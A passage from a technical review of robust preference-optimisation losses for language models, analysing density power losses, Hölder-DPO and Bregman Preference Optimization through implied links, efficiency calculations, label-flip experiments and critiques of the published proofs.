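Differentiating, with dp/du = p(1 − p), gives the gradient weight

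(1 + γ)(1 − p) [ p^γ(1 − p) + p(1 − p)^γ ].

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the square bracket unchanged, so it cancels in the implied-link formula, leaving σ(u) for every γ. The loss is proper, and the implied annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly as in DPO. As γ approaches 0, the bracket approaches 1 and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. At γ = 1, the loss is 2(1 − p)² − 1. Apart from the factor of 2 and the constant, this is the squared error on probabilities, which is called the Brier score in forecasting and the Savage loss when written as a margin loss.

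| γ | u = −8 | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.004 |
| 1 (Brier, Savage) | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Every γ above zero makes the loss redescending, but when γ is small, the weight on labels that contradict the model falls slowly as the margin grows. At γ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a margin of 8 still has about the same weight as a label at the start of training.

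### What the robustness costs

The cost in precision is easiest to calculate when the model has one parameter. Let x be the difference between two answers in some feature, such as accuracy, and let the probability that annotators prefer answer A be p = σ(θx). Set y to 1 if the label favours A and 0 otherwise. For a loss whose implied link is logistic, each label contributes to the gradient an amount

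w(u)(y − p)x,

where w does not depend on which answer won. For DPO, w is 1. For the density power loss it is the square bracket above, and for the Brier score it is proportional to p(1 − p). If a link has a different slope, as with the exponential and Hellinger losses, rescaling the margin first puts the loss in this form.

Write v = p(1 − p), the variance of one label. Applying the general variance formula to this gradient, and dividing the variance of maximum likelihood by the result, gives the efficiency:

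(E[w v x²])² / (E[w² v x²] × E[v x²]).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if w is the same for all comparisons in the data. Suppose θ = 1, and x is equally often 1 (close pairs) or 4 (clear pairs). Annotators then pick the better answer on 73% of close pairs and 98% of clear pairs, so v is 0.197 on close pairs and 0.018 on clear ones. But x² is 16 times larger on clear pairs, so they supply 59% of the information about θ. The Brier score gives clear pairs one-eleventh the weight of close pairs and loses most of the information they supply.

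For the Brier score, E[w v x²] is 0.0218, E[w² v x²] is 0.00384 and E[v x²] is 0.240, so the efficiency is 0.52. The Brier score therefore needs almost twice as many clean labels as DPO for the same precision. It gives clear pairs too little weight, while the exponential loss gives them too much and has an efficiency of 0.81.

The next table adds the margin that each loss estimates from unlimited data when labels are flipped at random. The true margin is 1, and margins are on the scale of each loss's implied link.

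| Loss | Efficiency, clean labels | Estimate, 10% flips on all pairs | Estimate, 10% flips on clear pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log (DPO) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Density power, γ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Density power, γ = 1 (Brier) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Hellinger, label by label | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Exponential | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The density power loss has an efficiency of 0.98 here with γ = 0.1 and 0.88 with γ = 0.25. The Hellinger distance is fully efficient on large counts, but it is the least efficient loss in the table when applied to one label at a time. It also has the least bias, which agrees with what Fujisawa and Eguchi found for the γ-divergence.

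### Why flips on close pairs get through

The robust losses undo much of the damage when only clear pairs contain errors. When errors fall on all pairs, the Brier score improves DPO's estimate only from 0.55 to 0.60 and halves the efficiency.

A flipped label on a clear pair is an outlier, since the model gives it a probability of 2%. On a close pair, a flipped label has the same probability p as a sincere minority choice, so no function of p can treat them differently. Flips lower the share of labels for the better answer on close pairs from 73% to 68%. Fitting the close pairs alone therefore gives θ = 0.78, while fitting the clear pairs alone gives 0.51. Every loss in the table gives an estimate between these two values, and even a loss that ignored the clear pairs would get no higher than 0.78.

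Pooling doesn't solve this either. The example has only two kinds of comparison, so a statistician could pool the labels of each kind and fit the Hellinger distance to the two observed shares, as Lindsay's result requires. That would restore full efficiency on clean labels, but with 10% flips everywhere it gives 0.55, the same as DPO. Flips move both shares towards one half, and a lower θ can fit most of that shift.

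Modeling the label errors works much better here. The mixture likelihood with ε = 0.1 recovers θ = 1 exactly, as rDPO would. It needs about 3.3 times as many labels as DPO would need on clean data for the same precision, because random flips make each label less informative. With 1,000 noisy labels, its standard error is 0.12, whereas DPO's estimate is off by 0.45 however many labels there are.

In this example, we could even calculate ε from the labels, since two observed shares are enough to determine two unknowns. But this works only if the annotator is exactly logistic. An annotator with heavy-tailed noise could produce shares of 68% and 89% without any flipped labels. The robust losses assume less about the source of the errors, but they don't correct as much of the errors' effect.

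### Choosing the tuning parameter

The right γ depends on how much of the data is bad, which is usually unknown. Kuchibhotla and colleagues describe two standard methods for choosing it. Hong and Kim (2001) estimate the variance of the fitted parameters for each γ and choose the γ that minimises it. Bad data inflate the variance of the less robust fits, so contamination raises the chosen γ. Warwick and Jones (2005) minimise an estimate of the mean squared error, which adds the squared bias to the variance. They estimate the bias as the distance between the fitted parameters and a pilot estimate, a preliminary fit that is meant to be robust.

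The pilot estimate is unreliable when errors fall on all pairs. In the example above, a pilot from the Brier score would be 0.60. DPO's estimate of 0.55 would then appear to have a bias of 0.05, when the true bias is 0.45. Hong and Kim's method doesn't measure bias. Both methods can help choose among the density power losses, but neither would show that every loss in the family gives an estimate far from the true value.

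Neither method transfers easily to language models. The variance formula needs matrices with a row and a column for every parameter, and it assumes that training reaches a minimum, which DPO on single labels may not have. Han and colleagues instead tried several values of α and compared win rates. This selects for good answers, but a high win rate doesn't show that the chosen α matches the error rate in the labels. The loss may just have moved the model a suitable distance from its reference.

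## What does Hölder-DPO assume about errors?

Hölder-DPO (Fujisawa et al., NeurIPS 2025) applies the density power divergence to preference labels. It trains a model, estimates the share of wrong labels, and flags the most suspicious ones. It needs neither a known flip rate nor a set of clean labels, because it assumes that the true model would give a wrong label almost zero probability. That assumption is reasonable for pairs with a clear winner but not for close ones. The loss in the experiments also differs from the divergence in the theory, and at its default setting it carries no information about how strong a preference is.

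### From the Hölder divergence to a robust objective

DPO minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the labels to the model. Hölder-DPO uses a divergence built from two sums instead. As before, d(x) is the share of the data with value x, and m(x) is its probability under the model. Let

S = Σ d(x) m(x)^γ and T = Σ m(x)^(1+γ).

S is the average of m^γ over the data, and T is what that average would be if the data came from the model. Apart from a term that training cannot change, the Hölder divergence is

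φ(S/T) × T,

where φ is any continuous function with φ(1) = −1 and φ(h) ≥ −h^(1+γ). Under these conditions, Hölder's inequality guarantees that the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the model matches the data.

Fujisawa and colleagues consider two choices of φ. Setting φ(h) = γ − (1+γ)h gives γT − (1+γ)S, which is the density power divergence up to a factor. Setting φ(h) = −h^(1+γ) gives a version of the γ-divergence. Both are robust, but they choose the density power divergence because only it also lets them estimate the share of wrong labels.

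The proof that the method is redescending uses the influence function. Only S depends on the data, so a flipped label affects the parameters only through S. Differentiating p^γ, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label, gives the label's DPO gradient multiplied by p^γ. As p approaches zero, DPO's weight approaches 1 but p^γ approaches zero, so the label's influence also approaches zero if the gradients of the model's log-probabilities stay bounded. At the default γ = 2, if the model favors the response the label rejects by a margin of 4, the label's DPO gradient is multiplied by 0.0003.

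One step of the published proof is unsound. A lemma states that two averages must each be zero at the minimum because their weighted sum is zero, but this does not follow. The loss used in training is still redescending, as the gradient weight given below shows.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels

If wrong labels have no influence, the remaining data look like the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε. A model whose probabilities add up to 1 cannot match that. Fujisawa and colleagues borrow a remedy from the statisticians Kanamori and Hironori Fujisawa, which is to multiply the model by a free number ξ and fit ξ as well. The objective becomes

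γ ξ^(1+γ) T − (1+γ) ξ^γ S,

and setting its derivative with respect to ξ to zero gives ξ = S/T. Under the γ-divergence ξ would cancel, which is why that version cannot estimate the error rate.

Suppose the model is correct and a share ε of the labels is flipped. Then

S = (1 − ε)T + ε × (average of p^γ over flipped labels).

If the average over flipped labels is zero, 1 − ξ equals ε. The algorithm then sorts all labels by p and flags the lowest ones, up to the estimated share. Since p rises with the margin, these are the labels that disagree most with the trained model. The sorting needs only probabilities, so it takes much less computation than calculating an influence function for every label.

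### The tail assumption on a close pair and a lopsided one

The estimate relies on the assumption that p^γ, averaged over flipped labels, is close to zero under the true model. Fujisawa and colleagues call this tail contamination, because the errors must lie in the tail of the clean distribution. With this assumption, they don't have to assume that errors are rare.

The table tests the assumption on two pairs at γ = 2. Annotators prefer the better answer 73% of the time on the close pair (true margin 1) and 98% of the time on the lopsided one (true margin 4).

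| | Close pair | Lopsided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average of p² over faithful labels | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Average of p² over flipped labels | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Estimated share of flips when the true share is 20% | 10% | 20% |

The estimate is nearly exact on the lopsided pair, where flipped labels are easy to tell from faithful ones. On the close pair, as in the earlier example, the two look much alike. The average over flipped labels is about half the average over faithful ones, so the estimate misses about half of the errors.

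Raising γ helps only a little. On the close pair, the average over flipped labels is 48% of the average over faithful ones at γ = 2. As γ grows, the ratio falls towards 37%, the odds of a sincere minority choice, so no value of γ makes the flips negligible.

Hölder-DPO therefore also assumes that annotators nearly always agree about which answer is better. Fujisawa and colleagues say they treat the majority opinion as the true target and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, but inappropriate where minority views matter, as in deliberation.

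### The loss in the code

The theory needs the sum T. Fujisawa and colleagues treat a whole record, consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, as one observation, so T runs over every possible prompt and pair of answers. Nobody can compute that. They replace it with the average of p^(1+γ) over the labels in the dataset, which gives the loss

f(u) = −(1+γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ), with p = σ(u).

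The code, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) released as *HolderDPO*, uses the same formula as a drop-in replacement for DPO's loss.

Statisticians have a more accurate way to handle such sums. *Minimizing robust density power-based divergences for general parametric density models* (Okuno, 2023) estimates the gradient of T without bias, using a few samples drawn from the model at each training step. Ten samples per step were enough in Okuno's experiments. Samples from another distribution also work if each sample's term is divided by the probability of drawing that sample. Hölder-DPO averages over the recorded labels without this correction.

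For preference labels, the sum can be computed exactly without sampling because each pair has only two terms, p^(1+γ) and (1 − p)^(1+γ). The loss in the code leaves out γ(1 − p)^(1+γ), the part for the unrecorded label.

This omission changes the implied annotator. The gradient weight of the loss is

γ(1+γ) p^γ (1 − p)².

Dividing the weight at −u by the weight at u gives (p/(1 − p))^(2−γ), or e^((2−γ)u), so the implied link is

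σ((2 − γ)u).

The exact density power divergence implies σ(u) for every γ. The table shows what the implemented loss predicts when 80% of annotators prefer an answer and the model can set the margin freely.

| γ | Implied link | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | σ(2u) | 67% |
| 0.5 | σ(1.5u) | 72% |
| 1 | σ(u) | 80% |
| 1.5 | σ(0.5u) | 94% |
| 2 | no usable link | 100% |

At γ = 1, the loss is (1 − p)² − 1, the squared error on probabilities. It matches the exact divergence except for a constant and a factor of 2. Near γ = 0, the implemented loss, after rescaling, approaches −log p + p instead of the DPO loss.

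At the default, γ = 2, the loss is 2p³ − 3p², which is symmetric because f(u) + f(−u) is always −1. Fitting it therefore identifies only which response the majority prefers, and the fitted p does not estimate a preference probability. The exact divergence at γ = 2 would instead give 1.5 times the squared error plus a constant.

Symmetry also keeps uniform flips from changing which model is best, even on close pairs, where the tail assumption fails. The density power divergence is therefore not needed to explain why Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 resists randomly flipped labels. The loss behaves like a sharper version of the sigmoid loss, with a weight of 0.375 at a margin of zero, 0.07 at ±2 and 0.002 at ±4. The flat tails slow the growth of margins but do not stop it. When a model trains on a single pair whose labels all agree, 1,000 of the steps described earlier raise the margin to about 4.7, compared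 with 6.9 for DPO.

Above γ = 2, the sign of the link reverses, and the point where the average gradient is zero becomes a maximum of the expected loss. Suppose γ = 6 and 60% of the recorded labels favour the better answer. If the model's margin for that answer falls below −0.10, training on average lowers it further, so the model prefers the worse answer more strongly. If the margin starts at zero, training on average raises it at first, but a small early drop could take it below −0.10.

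Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarseness of the approximation as a limitation. They mention importance sampling as a more precise alternative but leave it to future work, because a good sampling distribution is hard to choose for language models. They also report that the loss keeps the divergence's robustness in practice. Their experiments support this, but they measure answer quality and the detection of flipped labels, neither of which requires p to be a correct preference probability.

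### What the estimate measures

The estimate of ξ has to change along with the loss. If T is replaced by an average over the recorded labels, S/T can never be less than 1, because p^(1+γ) is never larger than p^γ. The estimated share of wrong labels would then always be zero. Fujisawa and colleagues correct this by multiplying the ratio by the average of p. (Their final formula prints a minimum where it must mean a maximum, since as written it could never give a positive share.)

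After the correction, the estimated share of wrong labels equals

(covariance of p and p^γ) / (average of p^(1+γ)),

with both quantities taken over the dataset. The formula therefore measures how much the model's probabilities vary between labels. If p is 1 for every clean label and 0 for every flipped one, it gives exactly the share of flips, which is the case that Fujisawa and colleagues use to check it. Other cases are less favourable.

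Suppose the trained model contradicts 40% of the labels and every margin has the same size. At γ = 2, the estimate is 9% if the margins are ±0.5, 34% if they are ±2, and 39% if they are ±4. A model trained for longer gives a higher estimate even when it disagrees with the same labels. For a fixed model, raising γ in the formula never lowers the estimate.

The estimate can be well above zero even when no label is wrong. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are like the close pair above and half are like the lopsided one, no labels are flipped, and the model predicts every preference rate correctly. The formula then gives an estimated error rate of 13%, because sincere minority choices also have a low p. If training instead pushes every margin to an extreme, the estimate becomes the share of labels on the minority side, which is 14%.

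### Flipped labels in film reviews

In the main controlled test, GPT-2-large continues film reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier serves as the true reward. The setup follows Chowdhury and colleagues' test of rDPO. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random and trained each method for three passes over the data, with β = 0.1 and ten random seeds.

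Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as flips increased. It kept improving during training after the other methods had levelled off. Its estimate of the share of flips was accurate up to 20% and then rose too slowly. Fujisawa and colleagues attribute this underestimate to the model getting slightly worse as noise increases, but margins that are still moderate would have the same effect.

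The next table shows results for different values of γ with 40% of the labels flipped. The last two columns are calculated from the estimate and the precision, which is the share of flagged labels that were flipped.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share of flips | Precision | Flips found | Wrong labels left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 24% |
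| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 10% |

The worst result is at γ = 1, the only value at which the implemented loss matches the exact divergence and recovers preference probabilities. In this test, departing from the theory did no harm, partly because the classifier never contradicts itself, so there were no preference rates to recover. With human annotators split 60 to 40, a loss that keeps only the majority's side would treat their preference as certain.

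With the default γ = 2, nearly all the flagged labels are wrong, but the method finds only a little over half of the flipped labels. Deleting the flagged labels would leave 24% of the remaining ones wrong. γ = 6 comes closest to the true error rate and also has the highest reward, but a developer who did not know the true rate could not tell that 6 was the right choice.

It is unclear how strong the comparison methods were. Fujisawa and colleagues' list of training settings doesn't include the flip rate assumed for rDPO or cDPO, and both methods are identical to DPO if that rate is zero. In Chowdhury and colleagues' version of the test, rDPO reached an average reward of 0.99 with 40% flips, above every Hölder-DPO result in the table. The two studies differ in other settings, so this doesn't show that rDPO is better, but the ranking may depend on those settings.

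### Dialogue

The second test used the 42,500 training examples in Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 rewrote low-quality answers. Fujisawa and colleagues again flipped up to 40% of the labels, and trained Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.8 billion). GPT-4.1 nano judged each model's answers against the preferred answers in the test set.

Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both models. With Phi-2, it was the only method to win more than half of its comparisons against the GPT-4 answers. It also estimated the flip rate and found the flipped labels almost perfectly. The tail assumption is probably close to true for this dataset, because a model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style and then score one answer far above the other in almost every pair.

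The experiments on larger models used OASST1, a multilingual dataset of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped. Compressing the models and training only a small set of added parameters saved memory. The table shows win rates.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO gained 5.1 points over DPO on the smaller model and 4.5 on the larger one. Dr. DPO, which also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, gained half as much on the smaller model and about 40% as much on the larger one. Every run included added flips, so some of the gain over DPO may have nothing to do with wrong labels. Other methods discussed earlier beat DPO even without added flips.

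### A quarter of Anthropic's labels

Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to the original Anthropic dialogue data, without flipping any labels. Using Phi-2, they estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, the highest share among the three datasets they measured. This agrees with earlier reports that more than 25% of the feedback in this dataset is inconsistent.

The 25% could be too high or too low. On the film reviews, the same method with the same γ reported 24% when the true flip rate was 40%. In the example with close and lopsided pairs, the formula gave 13% even though no labels were wrong. The 25% is best read as roughly the share of labels that conflict with what Phi-2 learned from the rest of the data, which may or may not be errors.

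In the flagged examples that Fujisawa and colleagues print, a user asks how to take cocaine or where to hide a camera. In each example, both answers help to some extent, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flipped label in terms of helpfulness, but an annotator thinking about harm could have chosen the same answer on purpose.

Deleting the flagged labels and training again improved the win rate of every method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. Fujisawa and colleagues find this unsurprising because simpler methods can align a model more effectively once the noise is gone. They suggest using Hölder-DPO as a filter before ordinary training.

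If Hölder-DPO is most useful for finding wrong labels, the ranking of labels matters more than the loss, and any trained preference model can produce one. Fujisawa and colleagues did not test whether deleting the quarter of labels that an ordinary DPO model contradicts most would have worked as well. In Liang and colleagues' experiment on summaries, the highest-loss labels included far fewer flipped ones when the model was trained with DPO than with ROPO, so a robust loss may well give a better ranking. But ROPO's loss is mostly the sigmoid loss, which is unrelated to the tail assumption or the scale parameter ξ.

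## What do power losses on probability ratios assume?

Hölder-DPO applies a power divergence to the probability of a label. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bregman Preference Optimization (BPO), which applies a divergence from the same 1998 paper by Basu and co-authors to the odds against the label. (This is a different Kim from the one behind DPO-PRO.) BPO keeps DPO's assumption that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. The power divergence was designed to give less weight to data that contradict the model, but when applied to odds, it gives such labels more weight.

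### Matching odds

Suppose annotators prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability P. The odds against a label for y⁺ are then (1 − P)/P, and the model's version of these odds is

R = (1 − p)/p = e^(−u).

R is small when the model's ranking matches the label and large when it doesn't. It is 0.02 at a margin of 4 and 55 at a margin of −4. If 80% of annotators prefer y⁺, training should bring R to 0.25, which corresponds to a margin of 1.39.

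Kim and colleagues treat DPO as a way to estimate this ratio. A correct estimate for every pair determines the model, because R fixes how much more probable one answer is than another, and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1.

They measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. It starts from any strictly convex function h:

B(a, b) = h(a) − h(b) − h′(b)(a − b).

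B is the height of the curve h at a above its tangent at b. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents, so B is positive unless a = b. BPO averages B over the labels, with the annotators' odds as a and the model's R as b. For any such h, the average is lowest when the odds and R agree on every pair, which is also where DPO's expected loss is lowest. All members of the family therefore share DPO's optimum, provided that the model is flexible enough to match every pair and the preference probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

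Nobody observes the annotators' odds, so the loss needs one more step. The odds enter through the product h′(R) × (1 − P)/P. Labels for y⁺ occur with probability P, so on average this product contributes (1 − P)h′(R). The factor 1 − P is how often the opposite label occurs, which means that training can collect this term from the opposite labels. Reversing a label turns R into 1/R, and the loss on one label becomes

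f = R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

The gradient weight of a BPO loss on the margin u is R²h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R. Changing u to −u multiplies this weight by e^u, so the implied link is σ(u) for every h, and all BPO losses are therefore proper.

Conversely, any smooth margin loss that always decreases and implies the link σ(u) comes from some h. For example, h(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)) gives the Savage loss, apart from a constant. So BPO includes redescending losses, although Kim and colleagues don't try any.

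### KLIEP, LSIF and SBA

Kim and colleagues take their choices of h from density ratio estimation, a branch of statistics that estimates the ratio of two distributions from a sample of each. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) showed that many of its methods, including KLIEP (Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), minimise a Bregman divergence.

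For KLIEP, h(R) = R log R − R and h′(R) = log R. The formula gives R log R − (R log R − R) − log(1/R), which simplifies to R + log R. The table gives the results in terms of the margin, without constants.

| Name | h(R) | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | [R log R − (1+R) log(1+R)]/2 | log(1 + e^(−u)) | σ(−u) |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | e^(−u) − u | e^(−u) + 1 |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | e^(−2u) − 2e^u | 2e^(−2u) + 2e^u |
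| SBA | (R^(1+λ) − R)/(sλ(λ+1)) | e^(−(λ+1)u)/(s(λ+1)) − e^(λu)/(sλ) | (e^(−(λ+1)u) + e^(λu))/s |

KLIEP's loss is, up to a factor of 2, the same loss we got earlier by using both halves of Zhou and colleagues' theorem on randomly ordered answers.

Kim and colleagues propose SBA, the scaled Basu power loss. Its gradient weight is (R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ))/s, where λ sets the power. Setting s = 4 makes this weight 0.5 at the start of training for every λ, the same as DPO's. At λ = 1 the loss is LSIF divided by 8, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes KLIEP divided by 4.

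At λ = −1/2, the two terms of the loss combine into e^(−u/2). This is the exponential loss that Tang and colleagues had already tried in GPO, but with the margin halved, so the link is σ(u) instead of σ(2u). It is also the mildest loss in the family. Replacing λ with −1 − λ leaves the loss unchanged, and moving λ away from −1/2 in either direction raises the weight at every margin except zero.

### Weights in the two tails

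The next table shows the weights with s = 4.

| Loss | u = −4 | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 2 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −1/2 (exponential) | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SBA, λ = 0 (KLIEP) | 13.9 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 745 | 13.7 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 13.7 |
| SBA, λ = 1.2 | 1,659 | 20.4 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 30.4 |

Under SBA with λ = 1, one label that contradicts a margin of 4 has as much influence as about 1,500 labels at the start of training. The density power divergence with γ = 1, applied to probabilities, gives the same label a weight of 0.07. A contradicting label's influence is also unbounded under IPO, but it grows linearly with the margin, not exponentially as it does under SBA.

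This is easy to miss in Kim and colleagues' analysis because they measure the gradient with respect to R instead of u. On that scale, even DPO seems to give little weight to contradicting labels, with a weight of 0.018 at u = −4. Converting to the margin multiplies each weight by R, because a small change in the margin changes R a great deal when R is large. They also describe λ as a choice between labels the model is more confident about and labels it is less confident about. This description is incomplete but accurate, since SBA multiplies DPO's weight by the same factor at u and −u. At λ = 1 and a margin of 4 in either direction, the factor is about 760.

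### Why a robust divergence magnifies errors

Sugiyama and colleagues introduced the power divergence to density ratio estimation as a robust method. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains why it can be robust. Compared with KLIEP, the power divergence weights each observation by a power of its estimated ratio, so outliers count for less if their ratios tend to be below 1.

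BPO uses each label twice. As recorded, the label belongs to the sample for the ratio's denominator and has a ratio of R. With its answers swapped, it represents the sample for the numerator and has a ratio of 1/R. When a label contradicts the model, 1/R is small, and the power suppresses that half of the label's effect. At λ = 1 and u = −4, this half contributes 0.018. But R is about 55, and the other half contributes R², or about 2,980. Dividing the total by s = 4 gives the 745 in the table. The argument for robustness assumes that outliers have small ratios, but a flipped label on a clear pair always has a large ratio in one of its two uses.

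For DPO the halves are equal. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) connects this to a property of the log loss's generating function, h(t) = t h(1/t), which makes the loss the same whichever distribution is in the numerator.

The problem comes from estimating preference odds, so other uses of these estimators in language model training may not have it. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) applies KLIEP and LSIF to the ratio between the distribution of chosen answers and the reference model, so a chosen answer contributes only to the numerator. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the power divergence among its options for training agents. *TokenRatio* (2026) is closer to BPO. It assumes a Bradley-Terry preference between partial answers and matches the odds at every token.

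### Labels the model already agrees with

The right-hand side of the weight table is just as unusual, because under SBA with λ above 0, a label's weight eventually increases as the model agrees with it more. The term −e^(λu)/(sλ) falls without limit as the margin grows, so the loss on a single label has no lower bound. KLIEP's loss also has no lower bound, but it falls only linearly.

In the earlier example, where a model trains on one pair whose labels all agree, SBA with λ = 1 brings the margin to 8.8 after five steps and about 1,700 after six. DPO brings it to 2.3 after ten. The theorem about the shared optimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both answers sometimes win, and a pair with a single label has only one winner.

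Density ratio estimation has the same problem, which *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls train-loss hacking. It is a kind of overfitting that arises when highly flexible models such as neural networks minimise Bregman divergences on finite samples. That paper corrects the loss, whereas Kim and colleagues clip the ratio. They found that gradients sometimes became very large when R was too small, so in the dialogue experiments they kept R from falling below 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6.

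If clipping works in the usual way, a clipped value passes on no gradient, so a label stops affecting training once the margin exceeds 4.6. The loss then has a lower bound, and unanimous labels no longer drive the margin to infinity as they do under DPO. With Llama 3, Kim and colleagues also kept R below 100. The weight of a label that contradicts the model then rises steeply with the size of the contradiction, but drops to zero once the contradiction exceeds 4.6. They report no run of DPO with the same clipping, so it is unclear how much of BPO's advantage comes from the clipping and how much from the power.

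### An annotator who never gets an obvious comparison wrong

If the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, using SBA's weights instead of DPO's only makes the estimates less precise. The justification for SBA's weights therefore has to come from labeling errors that the model doesn't account for, and specifically from which comparisons contain them.

The table uses the earlier example of close pairs (true margin 1) and clear pairs (true margin 4). For each loss, it gives the efficiency on clean labels and the estimate of the close pairs' margin from unlimited data when 10% of labels are flipped on only one kind of pair.

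| Loss | Efficiency, clean labels | Flips on clear pairs only | Flips on close pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density power, γ = 1 (Brier) | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Log (DPO) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| SBA, λ = −1/2 (exponential) | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| SBA, λ = 1 (LSIF) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

SBA with λ = 1 relies almost entirely on the clear pairs. This is appropriate if annotators guess or follow an irrelevant habit when two answers are similar, but judge obvious differences with only the rare lapses that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Relying on clear pairs is a mistake if annotators sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random at a constant rate, which is close to the opposite of the behavior that suits SBA.

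SBA's assumption is partly reasonable, since people do confuse similar answers more often. But it has to hold very strictly, because a few flipped labels on the pairs with the largest margins can outweigh the rest of the data. A mistake in storing the two answers is as likely on those pairs as on any others.

### Dialogue

Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters for one pass over Anthropic's dialogue data, with β = 0.1 for every method. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the starting model's answers. Entropy measures how varied the answers are.

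| Method | Win rate against preferred answers | Win rate against starting model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| f-DPO, chi-squared | 53.5% | 72.0% | 2.37 |
| f-PO, α-divergence | 52.0% | 75.5% | 2.30 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
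| LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA, λ = 1.2 | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

SBA has the highest win rates and, unlike the better f-DPO and f-PO variants, produces more varied answers than DPO. The win rates are uncertain, though, because they come from only 100 prompts, which gives each a standard error of up to 5 points. Kim and colleagues also tried eight values of λ and reported the best. SBA's win rate was 48.0% at λ = −0.5, 53.5% at 0, 56.5% at 1 and 47.0% at 2.

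Scores in this sweep can differ by 5 or 6 points without any change in the shape of the loss. KLIEP and SBA at λ = 0 are the same loss up to a factor of 4, yet they scored 48.5% and 53.5%. LSIF and SBA at λ = 1 differ only by a factor of 8 and scored 50.5% and 56.5%. Kim and colleagues credit the better scale of SBA's gradients, and the unscaled power loss did fail to train from λ = 1.2 upwards. But they used the RMSprop optimiser, which divides gradients by their recent size and should cancel much of a constant factor, so some of the difference may be noise. For comparison, SBA's lead over DPO is 8.5 points.

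Han and colleagues had earlier reported that f-PO led DPO by 22.5 points when each was compared with the starting model. But when Kim and colleagues trained both methods themselves, f-PO with the α-divergence led by only 4 points.

With s = 4, every SBA loss has the same slope and curvature as DPO at a margin of zero, so the losses can differ only once margins grow. There is some evidence that the margins got far enough from zero for the tails to matter. Kim and colleagues plot the margins, which spread out more as λ rises, and suspect that this spread explains the better results. The need for clipping is further evidence that some margins became large and positive.

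Large negative margins were probably rare. At λ = 1.2, a single label at a margin of −4 has about 50 times the combined weight of a full batch of 64 labels at zero, so training would probably have gone badly if such margins were common. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about strongly contradicted labels. Kim and colleagues did not deliberately flip labels in any of their tests, so their results don't show how labeling errors affect SBA.

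They also argue that BPO has a theoretical advantage because f-DPO and the pairwise form of f-PO do not keep DPO's optimum. f-DPO changes the optimum by design. They are right that f-PO changes it too, but their proof is wrong. It uses the Jeffreys divergence, whose loss is (p − 1) log p, and treats p^(1−p) as the probability of the label. At p = 1/2, this would give both possible labels a probability of 71%, so the two would sum to more than 1. The implied-link formula avoids this problem and still shows that the optimum changes, because a p of 80% then corresponds to a 92% preference.

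### Summaries and chat benchmarks

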